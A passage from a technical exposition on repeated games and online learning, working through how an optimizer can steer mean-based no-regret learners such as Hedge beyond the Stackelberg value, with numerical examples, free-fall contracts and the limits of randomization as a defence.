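| Euclidean | $u^2/2$ | 0 | $\zeta<\alpha$ |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, $0<q<1$ | $-u^q/[q(1-q)]$ | 7% (for $q=1/2$) | $\zeta+\beta(1-q)<\alpha$ |
| Log barrier | $-\ln u$ | 15% | $\zeta+\beta<\alpha$ |

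The percentages use the same step size for all four rules to show the effect of the regularizer; in practice, a learner would tune each rule separately. The Euclidean rule gives an action zero probability once it is $1/\eta$, or about 95 units, behind the leader. The log barrier lowers the probability of trailing actions very slowly because its slope is steep near zero. With the common choice $\eta=T^{-1/2}$, $\alpha$ is 1/2, so the log-barrier condition holds only if the number of actions grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. A rule that doesn't meet one of these conditions may still pass the test.

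### Rules that fail

A rule fails this check if, on some sequence of payoffs, it keeps playing an action whose total payoff is far behind. A good test is a sequence in which the better action changes partway through. Suppose that for the first 4,000 of 10,000 rounds, action A has a payoff of 1 and action B has a payoff of 0, and then the two payoffs swap. A third action always has a payoff of 0. After 5,000 rounds, B's total is still 3,000 behind A's, and Hedge almost never plays B.

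A learner that restarts Hedge every 1,000 rounds discards A's lead at round 4,000 and starts playing B a third of the time. By round 5,000, it almost always plays B. It is still no-regret if the blocks between restarts get longer as $T$ grows, but its guarantee is weaker. Ten blocks of 1,000 rounds have a combined regret bound of about 234 units, compared with 74 for a single run of Hedge over all 10,000 rounds.

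Some learners restart only because they don't know $T$, typically at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. They also fail the check just after each restart. But Durmann and Kleber show that a learner that keeps its totals and shrinks the step size as $1/\sqrt t$, with a little exploration, passes with $\gamma_t=\ln(\sqrt t+5)/\sqrt t$. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes another variant of multiplicative weights for unknown horizons, called Rounded Mean-Based Doubling, that keeps the mean-based property.

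Discounting has a similar effect to restarting. Suppose the learner reduces all past payoffs by 1% each round and runs Hedge on the discounted totals with $\eta=0.1$. At round 5,000, B's discounted total is about 100 and A's is almost zero, so the learner plays B more than 99.9% of the time. Giving extra weight to only the last few rounds does not have this effect. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) discusses "optimistic" rules that count the latest payoff twice. This changes a gap by at most one unit, so optimistic Hedge still passes the check.

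Whether online gradient descent is mean-based depends on the version. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) lists it as mean-based, which is correct for the version that projects the scaled totals onto the set of valid probabilities, since that version is the Euclidean rule above. Another common version adjusts the previous round's probabilities and projects those. Once A has probability 1, this version discards any further lead A builds up. With $\eta=0.0105$, it puts all its probability on B about 190 rounds after the reversal, when B is still some 3,800 units behind.

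No-swap-regret rules fail this check for a different reason. Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example charges the low price for 2,000 weeks and the high price for the next 10,000. Large orders have the highest total until week 4,500, and small orders lead from then until week 12,000, when buying from the rival catches up. A mean-based shop therefore places mostly large orders and then mostly small ones. It earns about 5,000 units, as much as the best single order would have earned, so it has almost no external regret. But in each of the last 7,500 weeks, buying from the rival would have earned 0.1 units more than a small order, so the shop's swap regret is about 750. To avoid this regret, a shop that placed large orders in the low-price weeks has to buy from the rival in most of the high-price weeks, even while the rival's total is hundreds of units behind.

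Hartline describes a no-swap-regret construction that can depart from past averages because it runs a separate no-regret rule for each action and weights each rule's payoffs by the probability of playing that action. The learner's choice therefore depends on what it was playing when it saw each payoff, as well as on the payoff totals. No rule can be both mean-based and no-swap-regret in every game, because in Deng and colleagues' three-action game the optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly with the number of rounds against a mean-based learner, but not against a no-swap-regret learner.

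### Failing the test does not make a rule safe

A shop that always places a large order fails the test because it never reacts to its totals. The wholesaler can charge it the high price every round and earn 1 each time, which is above the Stackelberg value of 0.733.

A no-regret rule that fails this test can still be exploitable. Suppose an optimizer has a plan that beats the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in any long enough game against Hedge. If the learner restarts Hedge at regular intervals, the optimizer can restart its plan at the same times. Each block is then a shorter game against Hedge, and the plan works in it if the block is long enough. The restarts make the learner fail the test over the whole game, but the optimizer's gain over the Stackelberg value still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

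Discounting and gradient descent with repeated projection don't have such clean breaks, so this argument doesn't directly apply to them. Both react quickly to a reversal, which spoils a plan that depends on one long build-up. An optimizer might still gain from shorter cycles, even against a rule that fails the test. A guarantee for every matrix game requires showing that the learner's swap regret is low.

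## Working out how much an optimizer can gain

In the three-action game, the optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner by using a plan with only two phases. In Deng and colleagues' plan, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. The payoffs for $\varepsilon=0.1$ are as follows, with the learner's listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
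|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, so the best commitment earns the optimizer 0 over 10,000 rounds. The two-phase plan earns it about 9,000 against a learner that always plays the action that has done best so far, and about 7,400 against Hedge.

### A learner that follows the leader

Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. While the optimizer plays Top, Left's total rises by 0.1 per round, Mid's falls by 1 and Right's stays at 0. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's total falls by 1 per round and Mid's rises by 1.

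| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Left and Right |
| 7,500 | −2,000 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | Mid and Right |

If the learner breaks the tie in round 1 by playing Left, it plays Left for the first 5,500 rounds, and the optimizer earns nothing. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 4,500 rounds while the optimizer plays Bottom, the only combination that gives the optimizer 2. The optimizer's total is 9,000, or 0.9 per round.

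The learner earns 500 from Left while the optimizer plays Top, loses it in the first 500 rounds of Bottom, and earns 0 from Right, so its total is 0. The best single action would also have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is 0. (Follow-the-leader isn't a no-regret rule in general, but it does well here because the lead changes only once before the end.) If the learner had played Mid whenever it played Right, it would have gained 1 in each of those 4,500 rounds, so its swap regret is 4,500, or 0.45 per round.

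### Why old averages help the optimizer

From round 5,001 onward, the optimizer plays only Bottom, and the learner's best response is Mid. But Mid starts this phase 5,000 units behind Right and gains only one unit on it per round, so it doesn't catch up until the game ends. The learner plays Right because Right is a best response to the average of everything the optimizer has played so far, even though that average no longer matches the optimizer's current play. In the last 4,500 rounds, Bottom's share of the optimizer's past play rises from 9% to 50%, and Right is the best response throughout this range.

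In the two-phase plan, the optimizer plays Top and Bottom equally often, as it would if it committed to an even mixture. Under that commitment, its losses in Top rounds cancel its gains in Bottom rounds. Under the two-phase plan, it loses nothing in Top rounds because the learner plays Left in those rounds. The Top rounds still lower Mid's total by 5,000, which keeps the learner playing Right later.

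The plan would fail against a learner that adapts quickly. One example is the version of online gradient descent that adjusts the previous round's probabilities, with a step size of 0.0105. By round 5,000, this learner puts all its probability on Left. After the change to Bottom, it moves that probability to Mid within about 95 rounds, and the optimizer then loses 2 in every remaining round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list as an open question whether any other plan can beat the Stackelberg value by a linear amount against this rule.

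### The same plan against Hedge

Hedge changes actions gradually, and this costs the optimizer some of its gain. With $\eta=0.0105$, the optimizer's expected total is

$$-2\sum_{t=0}^{4999}\frac{1+e^{-\eta t}}{1+e^{-\eta t}+e^{0.1\eta t}}\;+\;2\sum_{s=0}^{4999}\frac{1-e^{\eta(s-5000)}}{1+e^{\eta(500-s)}+e^{\eta(s-5000)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of Top rounds already played, and $s$ is the number of Bottom rounds. The denominators are the sums of Hedge's three weights. The first sum is the expected number of Top rounds in which the learner plays Mid or Right, each of which lowers the optimizer's payoff by 2. The second is the expected number of Bottom rounds in which the learner plays Right, minus the expected number in which it plays Mid.

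| Optimizer's move | Expected rounds on Left | On Mid | On Right | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, 5,000 rounds | 4,325 | 37 | 638 | −1,350 |
| Bottom, 5,000 rounds | 501 | 66 | 4,433 | 8,735 |
| Total | 4,826 | 103 | 5,071 | 7,385 |

The optimizer therefore earns about 0.74 per round on average, though individual runs vary. Most of the shortfall from 9,000 comes from the Top phase. Left's lead over Right grows by only 0.1 per round, so Hedge still plays Right about 26% of the time after 1,000 rounds of Top. Approximating the sum by an integral gives about $\ln 2/(0.1\eta)\approx660$ rounds before Hedge settles on Left, close to the exact 675. The optimizer also loses about 265 units in the Bottom phase, nearly all of it late in the phase, when Mid has almost caught up and Hedge sometimes plays it. The change from Left to Right causes almost no further loss, because Hedge plays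 Right too early about as often as it plays Left too late.

The learner's expected total is about −40, so its external regret is about 40 units, or 0.004 per round. Monitoring only external regret would not reveal a problem, even though replacing Right with Mid would have gained the learner about 3,795 units. This gain is less than 4,500 because the learner also played Right in 638 Top rounds, in which Mid would have lost a unit.

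As the game gets longer, the optimizer's average payoff per round rises toward 0.9, the same as it earns against a learner that always plays the leader. Over a million rounds, with the learner's step size retuned to about 0.00105, the optimizer's expected total is about 884,000, or 0.88 per round.

The learner's payoff of 0.1 from Left also matters. If it were 0.01, the learner would leave Left sooner after the change to Bottom, and the optimizer would earn 9,900 against follow-the-leader. But Hedge would take much longer to settle on Left, and the optimizer's expected total over 10,000 rounds would be only about 5,160. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the payoff to $\sqrt\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the threshold in the definition of a mean-based rule. After $\sqrt\gamma\,T$ rounds of Top, Left is then $\gamma T$ ahead, and any $\gamma$-mean-based learner must play it almost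 all the time. Since $\sqrt\gamma$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, both delays take up a vanishing share of the game, and the optimizer earns $T-o(T)$. They present this as an existence result, which leaves open how common such games are.

### The optimizer's plan as a path

To find the best plan in other games, Deng and colleagues treat the learner's cumulative payoffs as a state that the optimizer can change. These totals are enough to predict a mean-based learner's next action unless the highest totals are close together.

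Suppose the learner has $N$ actions, and divide each total by $T$ so that the length of the game drops out. The state is then a point in $N$-dimensional space and starts at the origin. The space divides into regions $S_1,\dots,S_N$, where $S_j$ contains the points at which action $b_j$ has the highest total. A plan $\pi$ is a list of steps $(\alpha_i,t_i)$, in which the optimizer plays the mixed strategy $\alpha_i$ for a share $t_i$ of the game. Each step moves the state in a straight line,

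$$P_i=P_{i-1}+t_i\big(u_L(\alpha_i,b_1),\dots,u_L(\alpha_i,b_N)\big).$$

If a step would cross from one region into another, we split it at the border, so that each step lies in a single region $S_{j_i}$. If a step runs along a border, the optimizer may choose which of the adjoining regions counts, because a slight change to the path would usually put it inside that region. The plan's average payoff is

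$$U(\pi)=\sum_i t_i\,u_O(\alpha_i,b_{j_i}),$$

and $U^*$ is the highest average that any path can reach or approach. It is never below the Stackelberg value, since committing to one mixed strategy is a path with a single step.

In the three-action game $U^*=1-\varepsilon$, so the two-phase plan is the best path. To see why, let $\varepsilon=0.1$. Right leads only while the number of Bottom rounds is between 10% and 100% of the number of Top rounds. In that region each Bottom round earns 2 and each Top round loses 2. Suppose the state leaves Left's region for the last time after $n$ Top rounds and $0.1n$ Bottom rounds.

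- Before that point the optimizer can't have made a net profit. Left pays it nothing, and if it enters Right's region and later comes back to the border with Left, it must have played more Top than Bottom in between.
- After that point it can earn at most $2\times0.9n$, because Mid catches up once the numbers of Top and Bottom rounds are equal. It also can't earn more than 2 in each of the remaining $T-1.1n$ rounds.

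The limit of $1.8n$ rises with $n$ and the limit of $2(T-1.1n)$ falls. They meet at $n=T/2$, where both equal $0.9T$.

### What the theorem guarantees

Deng and colleagues consider plans that the optimizer fixes before the first round. They prove that, for any small $\delta>0$, some such plan earns at least $(U^*-\delta)T-o(T)$ in expectation against every mean-based learner, and that no such plan can guarantee $(U^*+\delta)T$ against all of them.

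In the proof of the guarantee, the optimizer follows a nearly optimal path. If its steps are mixed strategies, its random draws shift the learner's totals by at most order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, with high probability. This is small compared with the distances between totals, which are proportional to $T$ except near a border, so the learner plays the intended action in all but a small share of the rounds. For the upper limit, Deng and colleagues construct a mean-based learner that plays the worst action for the optimizer among those whose totals are within $\gamma T$ of the highest.

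This upper limit only rules out a plan that earns more than $U^*$ against every mean-based learner. A plan designed for a particular rule, such as Hedge with a known step size, might still earn more. The limit also doesn't cover optimizers that react to the learner's actions.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long a game must be for $U^*$ to be a good estimate. Against Hedge, the optimizer is still 0.16 per round below $U^*$ after 10,000 rounds. At that length, playing 46 more rounds of Top and 46 fewer of Bottom than in the even split would raise the expected total by about 40, because it keeps Mid further behind at the end.

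Deng and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the optimizer can push the learner's totals in any direction. The optimizer can't do this in the three-action game because it has only two moves, but the calculations above don't need this assumption.

### Simplifying the search for the best path

The theorem doesn't show how to compute $U^*$, and Deng and colleagues left open whether any algorithm, even an inefficient one, can do so in finite time. They made three observations that narrow the search.

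Only the differences between the totals affect the learner, so with $N$ learner actions the state needs only $N-1$ dimensions. With three actions, the state can be plotted in the plane.

Merging consecutive steps in the same region, using the average of their mixed strategies, doesn't change the plan's value. In the two-phase plan, the learner plays Left while the optimizer plays Top for 5,000 rounds and Bottom for 500. Merging these rounds gives a mixture of 10/11 Top and 1/11 Bottom for 55% of the game, followed by Bottom for the remaining 45%. The value is still $0.45\times2=0.9$. But an optimizer facing Hedge should still play all the Top rounds first, which gives Left a clear lead, because playing the mixture would keep Left and Right roughly tied and Hedge would play Right about half the time.

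The problem is also scale-invariant. If every step takes twice as long, the path passes through the same regions and the optimizer earns twice as much. An optimizer that can move the state from a point $P$ to $\lambda P$, for some $\lambda\ge1$, can therefore repeat the same sequence of steps indefinitely, with each repetition $\lambda$ times as long as the last. The average payoff of such a cycle can't exceed $U^*$.

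These observations led Deng and colleagues to conjecture that the best average always comes from a path with at most $N$ steps, each in a different region. The path either starts at the origin or forms a cycle from some point $P$ to $\lambda P$ with $\lambda\ge1$. The two-phase plan has two steps and starts at the origin, so it fits the conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, small games are easy to solve. For a fixed order of the regions, the best plan that starts at the origin solves a linear program whose variables are the time the optimizer spends on each action in each region. With three learner actions there are only 15 possible orders. The same method handles cycles for each value of $\lambda$. Even if the conjecture is false, every such program gives a plan the optimizer could use, so its optimal value is a lower bound on $U^*$. If that bound exceeds the Stackelberg value, Hedge is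 exploitable in that game. However, the number of orders grows very quickly with $N$, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that finding a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard in general.

### A case with a known solution

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) described the general problem as still open but solved it for a common type of contract. The optimizer is an employer who pays a worker a share of the value of each successful project, and the worker is a mean-based learner who chooses how much effort to put in.

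| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract earns the employer 1/3 per round, whether it pays the worker a share of 1/3, just enough for moderate effort, or 2/3, just enough for high effort. The employer can earn more by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game and nothing afterwards. At the switch, moderate and high effort each have a cumulative payoff of about $T/12$ for the worker. Without pay, high effort loses the worker 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the worker drops to moderate effort. Its cumulative payoff takes another $T/2$ rounds to fall to zero, the payoff from making no effort, so the worker continues moderate effort until the game ends. The employer earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 5/12.

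Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that a plan of this form is optimal whenever the employer pays a share of the project's value. The employer can efficiently compute the initial share and the time of the switch. The worker moves down through the levels of effort and never returns to an earlier one, so the best path has the first form in the conjecture. The result also covers more complicated payment schemes if the employer changes them only by scaling all payments by the same factor. Without that restriction, the employer can sometimes do better than any free-fall contract. This class of problems supports the conjecture but doesn't settle it for matrix games in general.

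### Why the optimizer needs to know the horizon

Both plans depend on knowing when the game will end. In the three-action game, an optimizer that expects 10,000 rounds earns nothing from a follow-the-leader learner if the game stops after 5,000. If the game continues past 10,000, Mid takes the lead and the optimizer loses 2 each time it plays Bottom. It can avoid these losses by mixing Top and Bottom almost evenly, but then it earns about 0 per round. By round 20,000 its average has fallen to 0.45, half of what it could have earned by planning for 20,000 rounds.

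The optimizer loses heavily if it restarts the plan against a learner that never discards its totals. After round 10,000, Left is 4,500 units behind Right and gains on it by only 0.1 each time the optimizer plays Top. The optimizer would have to play Top for 45,000 rounds before Left caught up, losing 2 in each because the learner would be playing Right. It couldn't recover these losses before round 100,000.

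Guruganesh and colleagues prove a general version of this for contracts. However small the percentage by which the employer wants to beat the best fixed contract, if the range of possible horizons is wide enough, no plan, even a randomized one, can guarantee that advantage for every horizon in the range. For any given range, some smaller advantage is still possible. Uncertainty about the horizon therefore reduces the gain the optimizer can guarantee but doesn't fully protect the learner.

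### The most any no-regret learner can lose

$U^*$ applies to mean-based learners. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* gives an upper limit that applies to every no-regret learner, and it is much easier to calculate. Let $q(a,b)$ be the share of rounds in which the players play $a$ and $b$, and solve

$$\max_q \sum_{a,b} q(a,b)\,u_O(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a,b} q(a,b)\big[u_L(a,b)-u_L(a,b')\big]\ge 0\ \text{ for every } b'.$$

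The program for the Stackelberg value required that, in the rounds where the learner played a given action, no other action would have done better. This program only requires that no single action would have done better than the learner's actual play over the whole game. If $V_{\text{ext}}$ is its maximum, an optimizer can't earn more than $V_{\text{ext}}T+o(T)$ against any no-regret learner, even if the optimizer reacts to the learner's moves. The paper also proves that for every game, the optimizer can earn this much against some no-regret learner.

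In the three-action game, $V_{\text{ext}}$ is $2(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, or about 1.048 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. To reach it, the optimizer plays Top for 4,762 rounds while the learner plays Left, then Bottom for 5,238 rounds while the learner plays Right. The optimizer earns about 10,476. The learner earns 476, exactly what it would have earned by playing Mid in every round, so it has no external regret.

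A mean-based learner wouldn't respond this way. When the optimizer changes to Bottom, Left is still 476 units ahead of Right, so a learner that follows the leader stays on Left for another 476 rounds. This learner also changes to Mid for the last 476 rounds. Against it, the same sequence of moves would earn the optimizer only about 7,620, less than the two-phase plan earns.

The learner that does concede 1.048 per round is artificial. It follows a schedule agreed in advance with the optimizer and switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule if the optimizer breaks the schedule too often. This switch protects it against other opponents, so it is still a no-regret learner. Nobody would choose such a rule in practice, but it shows that a no-regret guarantee alone can't rule out a loss of this size.

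The difference can be much larger. In the following game from the same paper, the third action always gives the learner a payoff of zero. The learner's payoff is again listed first.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| $a_2$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 1, but $V_{\text{ext}}$ is 2. A no-regret learner could play $b_2$ against $a_2$ in half the rounds and $b_3$ against $a_1$ in the other half. It would earn 0.5 per round, the same as if it had played $b_1$ or $b_2$ throughout. But after the opening rounds, at least one of $b_1$ and $b_2$ has a much higher total payoff than $b_3$, whatever the optimizer has played. A mean-based learner therefore almost never plays $b_3$, and the optimizer can't average more than 1. In this game Hedge is no more exploitable than a no-swap-regret rule.

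The paper uses this idea to tighten the upper limit for mean-based learners. It adds constraints that let the learner replace all its dominated actions (those that are never a best response) with one action and all its other actions with another. In the game above, this lowers the limit from 2 to 5/3, still well above the average of 1 that a mean-based learner concedes. In the three-action game, every action is sometimes a best response, so the extra constraints leave the limit at 1.048, above the $U^*$ of 0.9.

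### Applying the limit to the shop

If $V_{\text{ext}}$ equals the Stackelberg value, no optimizer can gain a linear amount by steering, whichever no-regret rule the learner uses. The game between the shop and the wholesaler turns out to be one of these, although the shop has three actions and the payoffs don't have a constant sum. For every price $a$ and every order $b$,

$$u_O(a,b)+\tfrac23\big[u_L(a,b)-u_L(a,\text{small order})\big]\;\le\;\tfrac{11}{15}\approx0.733.$$

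We can check this one cell at a time. A large order at the high price, for example, gives $1+\tfrac23(0-0.4)\approx0.733$, and a small order at the high price gives 0.5. Adding up the inequality over all rounds shows that the wholesaler's total is at most $0.733\,T$ plus two thirds of the shop's external regret. If the shop runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds with regret of at most 74 units, the wholesaler can expect at most about 7,383, compared with a Stackelberg total of 7,333. (The factor 2/3 is the dual variable for the small-order constraint, which linear-programming software normally reports along with the solution.)

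So charging a low price for months and then a high price gains the wholesaler almost nothing over the best commitment, and it can easily do worse. In the earlier example with 2,000 low-price weeks followed by 10,000 high-price weeks, the shop's swap regret was about 750, but the wholesaler averaged only 0.59 per week. High swap regret means that the shop missed chances to earn more, but the wholesaler doesn't necessarily profit from them.

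## Why the learner's own randomness does not protect it

A learner that draws its actions at random can still be steered, because only the draw itself is unpredictable. Durmann and Kleber define a learning rule as a deterministic map from what the learner has observed to a probability for each action. An optimizer that knows the rule can calculate these probabilities, and in a long game they are nearly all it needs to steer the learner.

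Random draws help in matching pennies, where the optimizer has to guess the learner's coin in every round. In the three-action game, the optimizer doesn't have to guess. During the second half of the two-phase plan, Hedge with $\eta=0.0105$ plays Right with a probability above 99% in about 3,600 of the 5,000 rounds, so the learner is still randomizing in those rounds but almost always draws the same action.

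### A plan that ignores the draws

In the two-phase plan, the opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000 rounds, whatever the learner does. In Braverman and colleagues' work, the seller likewise sets every price before the first sale, and the same schedule works for any distribution of the buyer's values.

Could the optimizer earn more by watching the draws and reacting to them? With full feedback it can't, at least on average. The learner finds out what every action would have paid, so its later probabilities depend on the optimizer's moves and not on which actions it happened to draw. Write $p_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$ for the probabilities in round $t$. A fixed sequence of moves then earns the optimizer an expected total of

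$$F(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_O\big(a_t,\,p_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big).$$

An optimizer that reacts to the draws plays different sequences in different runs, and its expected total is the average of $F$ over those sequences. This average can't exceed the largest value of $F$, which the optimizer could get by choosing the best sequence in advance. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* similarly notes that an adversary trying to hurt the learner gains nothing from seeing past decisions if future decisions don't depend on them.

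The argument assumes the optimizer knows the learner's rule. It also fails under bandit feedback, where the learner's draw determines which payoff it sees and so affects its later play.

### How far the total can stray from its average

An average of 7,385 against Hedge would be less worrying for the learner if the optimizer's total varied widely from run to run. It doesn't. Once the optimizer has fixed its plan, full feedback makes the learner's draws independent of each other, because the probabilities for all 10,000 rounds are already determined. Hoeffding's inequality then applies. If the optimizer's payoff in round $t$ lies in an interval of width $w_t$, its total $S$ satisfies

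$$\Pr\big[S\le \mathbb{E}[S]-s\big]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}\right).$$

In a Top round the optimizer gets 0 or −2, so the width is 2. In a Bottom round it gets −2, 0 or 2, so the width is 4. The squared widths sum to $5{,}000\times4+5{,}000\times16=100{,}000$. Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives $s=\sqrt{50{,}000\,\ln 100}\approx480$.

So the optimizer earns more than about 6,900 in at least 99% of runs. Its total would fall to the Stackelberg total of 0 only if the learner's random draws lowered it by 7,385, which has a probability below $10^{-470}$.

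Even this overstates the role of luck, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread in every round. The standard deviation of the total is only about 55 units, since the outcome of most rounds is nearly certain. The 1% margin also grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so over a million rounds it is about 4,800, compared with an average gain of 884,000.

Under bandit feedback the draws are no longer independent, but a cruder argument still works for any mean-based rule. In all but a vanishing share of the rounds, the learner plays each of the two unintended actions with probability at most $\gamma$, so the expected number of unintended actions in those rounds is at most $2\gamma T$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of more than $2\sqrt\gamma\,T$ unintended actions in those rounds is at most $\sqrt\gamma$. Both this probability and the share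 $2\sqrt\gamma$ go to zero as the game gets longer, though slowly for a rule like EXP3.

### Drawing the noise once or every round

Follow-the-perturbed-leader can draw its noise once, before the first round, or redraw it every round. Against a fixed plan, both versions play each action with the same probability in any given round, so the optimizer's expected total is the same. With exponential noise averaging 69 units, the two-phase plan earns about 8,150 against either version. The versions differ in how the learner's actions are related across rounds.

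| Two-phase plan, $T=10{,}000$ | New noise every round | One draw before round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's average total | 8,150 | 8,150 |
| Standard deviation | about 40 | about 1,000 |
| Total exceeded in 99% of runs | at least 7,660 | about 4,100 |

If the learner draws its noise only once, an unlucky draw hurts the optimizer for many rounds. Suppose Right's noise is $D$ units higher than Left's. Left catches up by only 0.1 per round while the optimizer plays Top, so the learner stays on Right for the first $10D$ rounds and the optimizer loses $20D$. The optimizer regains $2D$ later because the learner also returns to Right sooner. $D$ would have to be at least 500 to wipe out the optimizer's gain, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Over a million rounds with the noise retuned, the standard deviation of the gain is only about 1% of its average.

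The two versions also differ visibly in how often they change actions. According to *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation*, Hedge and the fresh-noise version may change actions in a constant share of all rounds, whereas a learner that reuses one draw changes on average at most a constant times $\sqrt{T\log K}$ times. The plan earns the same on average against both versions, even though the one that changes more often may look harder to exploit.

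Drawing the noise only once creates an additional weakness if the optimizer reacts to the learner's actions. Hutter and Poland (2005) warn in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* that such an opponent may work out the noise after a while and then force a large loss. In matching pennies, this can happen quickly. After the draw, the learner follows the leader with a fixed head start for one side of the coin. Whenever the optimizer can't yet tell what the learner will do, it plays the opposite of the learner's last action. It wins every round until the totals, including the head start, favor the other side and the learner switches. The switch reveals the head start precisely enough to predict every later action, because the totals then move back and forth between positions the optimizer has already seen.

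The optimizer loses at most two rounds, one at the start and one when the totals tip. If each round is worth one unit, it earns at least 9,996 units over 10,000 rounds in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. The game is constant-sum and gives the learner only two actions, and either property is enough to protect a no-regret learner. A learner that reuses its noise isn't protected because it isn't no-regret against an opponent that reacts. If the learner draws fresh noise every round, the bound given earlier for follow-the-perturbed-leader limits the optimizer's expected gain to about 520 units.

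Hutter and Poland prove that with fresh noise and full feedback, any bound on the learner's expected loss that holds for payoffs fixed in advance also holds against an opponent that reacts. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) gives a similar result for perturbed-leader rules with much larger sets of actions. But these results concern external regret, and the two-phase plan leaves the learner with hardly any, so they don't rule it out.

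### Larger noise

The plan works because Right's lead over Mid, up to 5,000 units, is much bigger than the noise. A learner could try to hide that lead by adding more noise. The table shows how this affects follow-the-perturbed-leader over 10,000 rounds. The last column shows how much reward the added noise loses in a very easy problem, where one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0.

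| Average noise per action | Optimizer earns from the two-phase plan | Learner loses in the easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 8,150 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 2,190 | 500 |
| 5,000 | −3,630 | 2,160 |

In a game of this length, larger noise weakens the plan, although an optimizer that knew about the noise might find a better one. The same noise protects the learner less in longer games. With average noise still at 1,000, the plan earns about 77,700 over 100,000 rounds, or 0.78 per round. To keep hiding a lead that grows in proportion to $T$, the noise must also grow in proportion to $T$.

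The learner can't afford that. With average noise $S$, its expected loss in the easy problem is about

$$\frac S2\left(1-e^{-T/S}\right).$$

If $S$ is always a tenth of $T$, this is about $T/20$, so the learner has linear regret. If $S$ grows more slowly than $T$, the rule is mean-based and the plan works in long enough games. If regret must stay sublinear, larger noise can delay the problem, but no choice of $S$ removes it.

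A learner that gives up low regret isn't safe either. Suppose a customer decides in each round whether to pay a supplier in advance, while the supplier decides whether to deliver. Both get 0 if the customer doesn't pay. If the customer pays, delivery gives each of them 1, and non-delivery gives the supplier 3 and the customer −4. The supplier's best commitment is to deliver 80% of the time, which earns it 1.4 per round. If the customer instead tosses a coin each round to decide whether to pay, the supplier can earn an average of 1.5 per round by never delivering, while the customer loses an average of 2.

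### Mixing in uniform play

The learner could instead play a uniformly random action in some rounds and run Hedge in the others. If it plays randomly in 10% of the rounds, the optimizer's expected total in the three-action game falls from 7,385 to about 5,980. To bring this total down to 0, the learner would have to play randomly in about 53% of the rounds. In a problem where one of three actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, that much random play reduces the learner's average reward by 0.35 per round.

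Any fixed share of random play causes linear regret in some problem. A share that shrinks to zero avoids this but leaves the rule mean-based, as with EXP3, which mixes in some uniform play.

### Random step sizes and secret choices of rule

Neither of these changes much, because the same plan works against every mean-based rule, as Deng and colleagues emphasize. The optimizer needs to know only the payoffs and the length of the game, not the step size, to choose when to switch from Top to Bottom.

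Suppose the learner tosses a coin before the game to choose whether to run Hedge with $\eta=0.005$ or $\eta=0.02$. The two-phase plan earns about 5,900 against the first and 8,150 against the second, an average of about 7,000. Drawing a new step size every round doesn't help either, because the learner's probabilities in each round are then an average of Hedge's probabilities for the different step sizes.

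The same reasoning applies when the learner secretly picks one of several rules at random. If every rule gives a badly trailing action a probability of at most $\gamma$, then so does the mixture, which is therefore also mean-based. A learner that secretly picks Hedge or follow-the-perturbed-leader with equal probability concedes about 7,770 on average, halfway between what it would concede with each.

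Keeping the rule secret may still deny the optimizer the extra gain from a plan tuned to that rule. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) mentions earlier work in which an optimizer that accounts for the learner's algorithm earns more than the value of the game, even in zero-sum games. Against a no-regret learner, any such extra gain in a zero-sum game is sublinear. In the three-action game, the optimizer can get the linear gain without knowing which mean-based rule the learner chose.

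If the learner picks its rule at random and the options include a rule of another kind, the two-phase plan could become unprofitable on average. The optimizer might then try to infer the rule from the learner's early play.

### Random restarts

Restarting is different because it discards the old totals that the plan depends on. Suppose the learner runs Hedge with $\eta=0.0105$ and clears all its totals with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in each round. A restart will usually happen soon after the switch to Bottom. The learner then has no record of how badly Mid did against Top, so it moves to Mid within a few hundred rounds. From then on, the optimizer loses 2 units in most rounds. If it keeps to the plan, it loses more than 10,000 units on average.

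But the optimizer has no reason to keep to the plan. It can usually see a restart, because for most of the plan the learner plays one action almost all the time, so a few draws of other actions show that the learner has started again. Watching the draws is useful against this kind of learner because the optimizer couldn't have calculated the restarts in advance.

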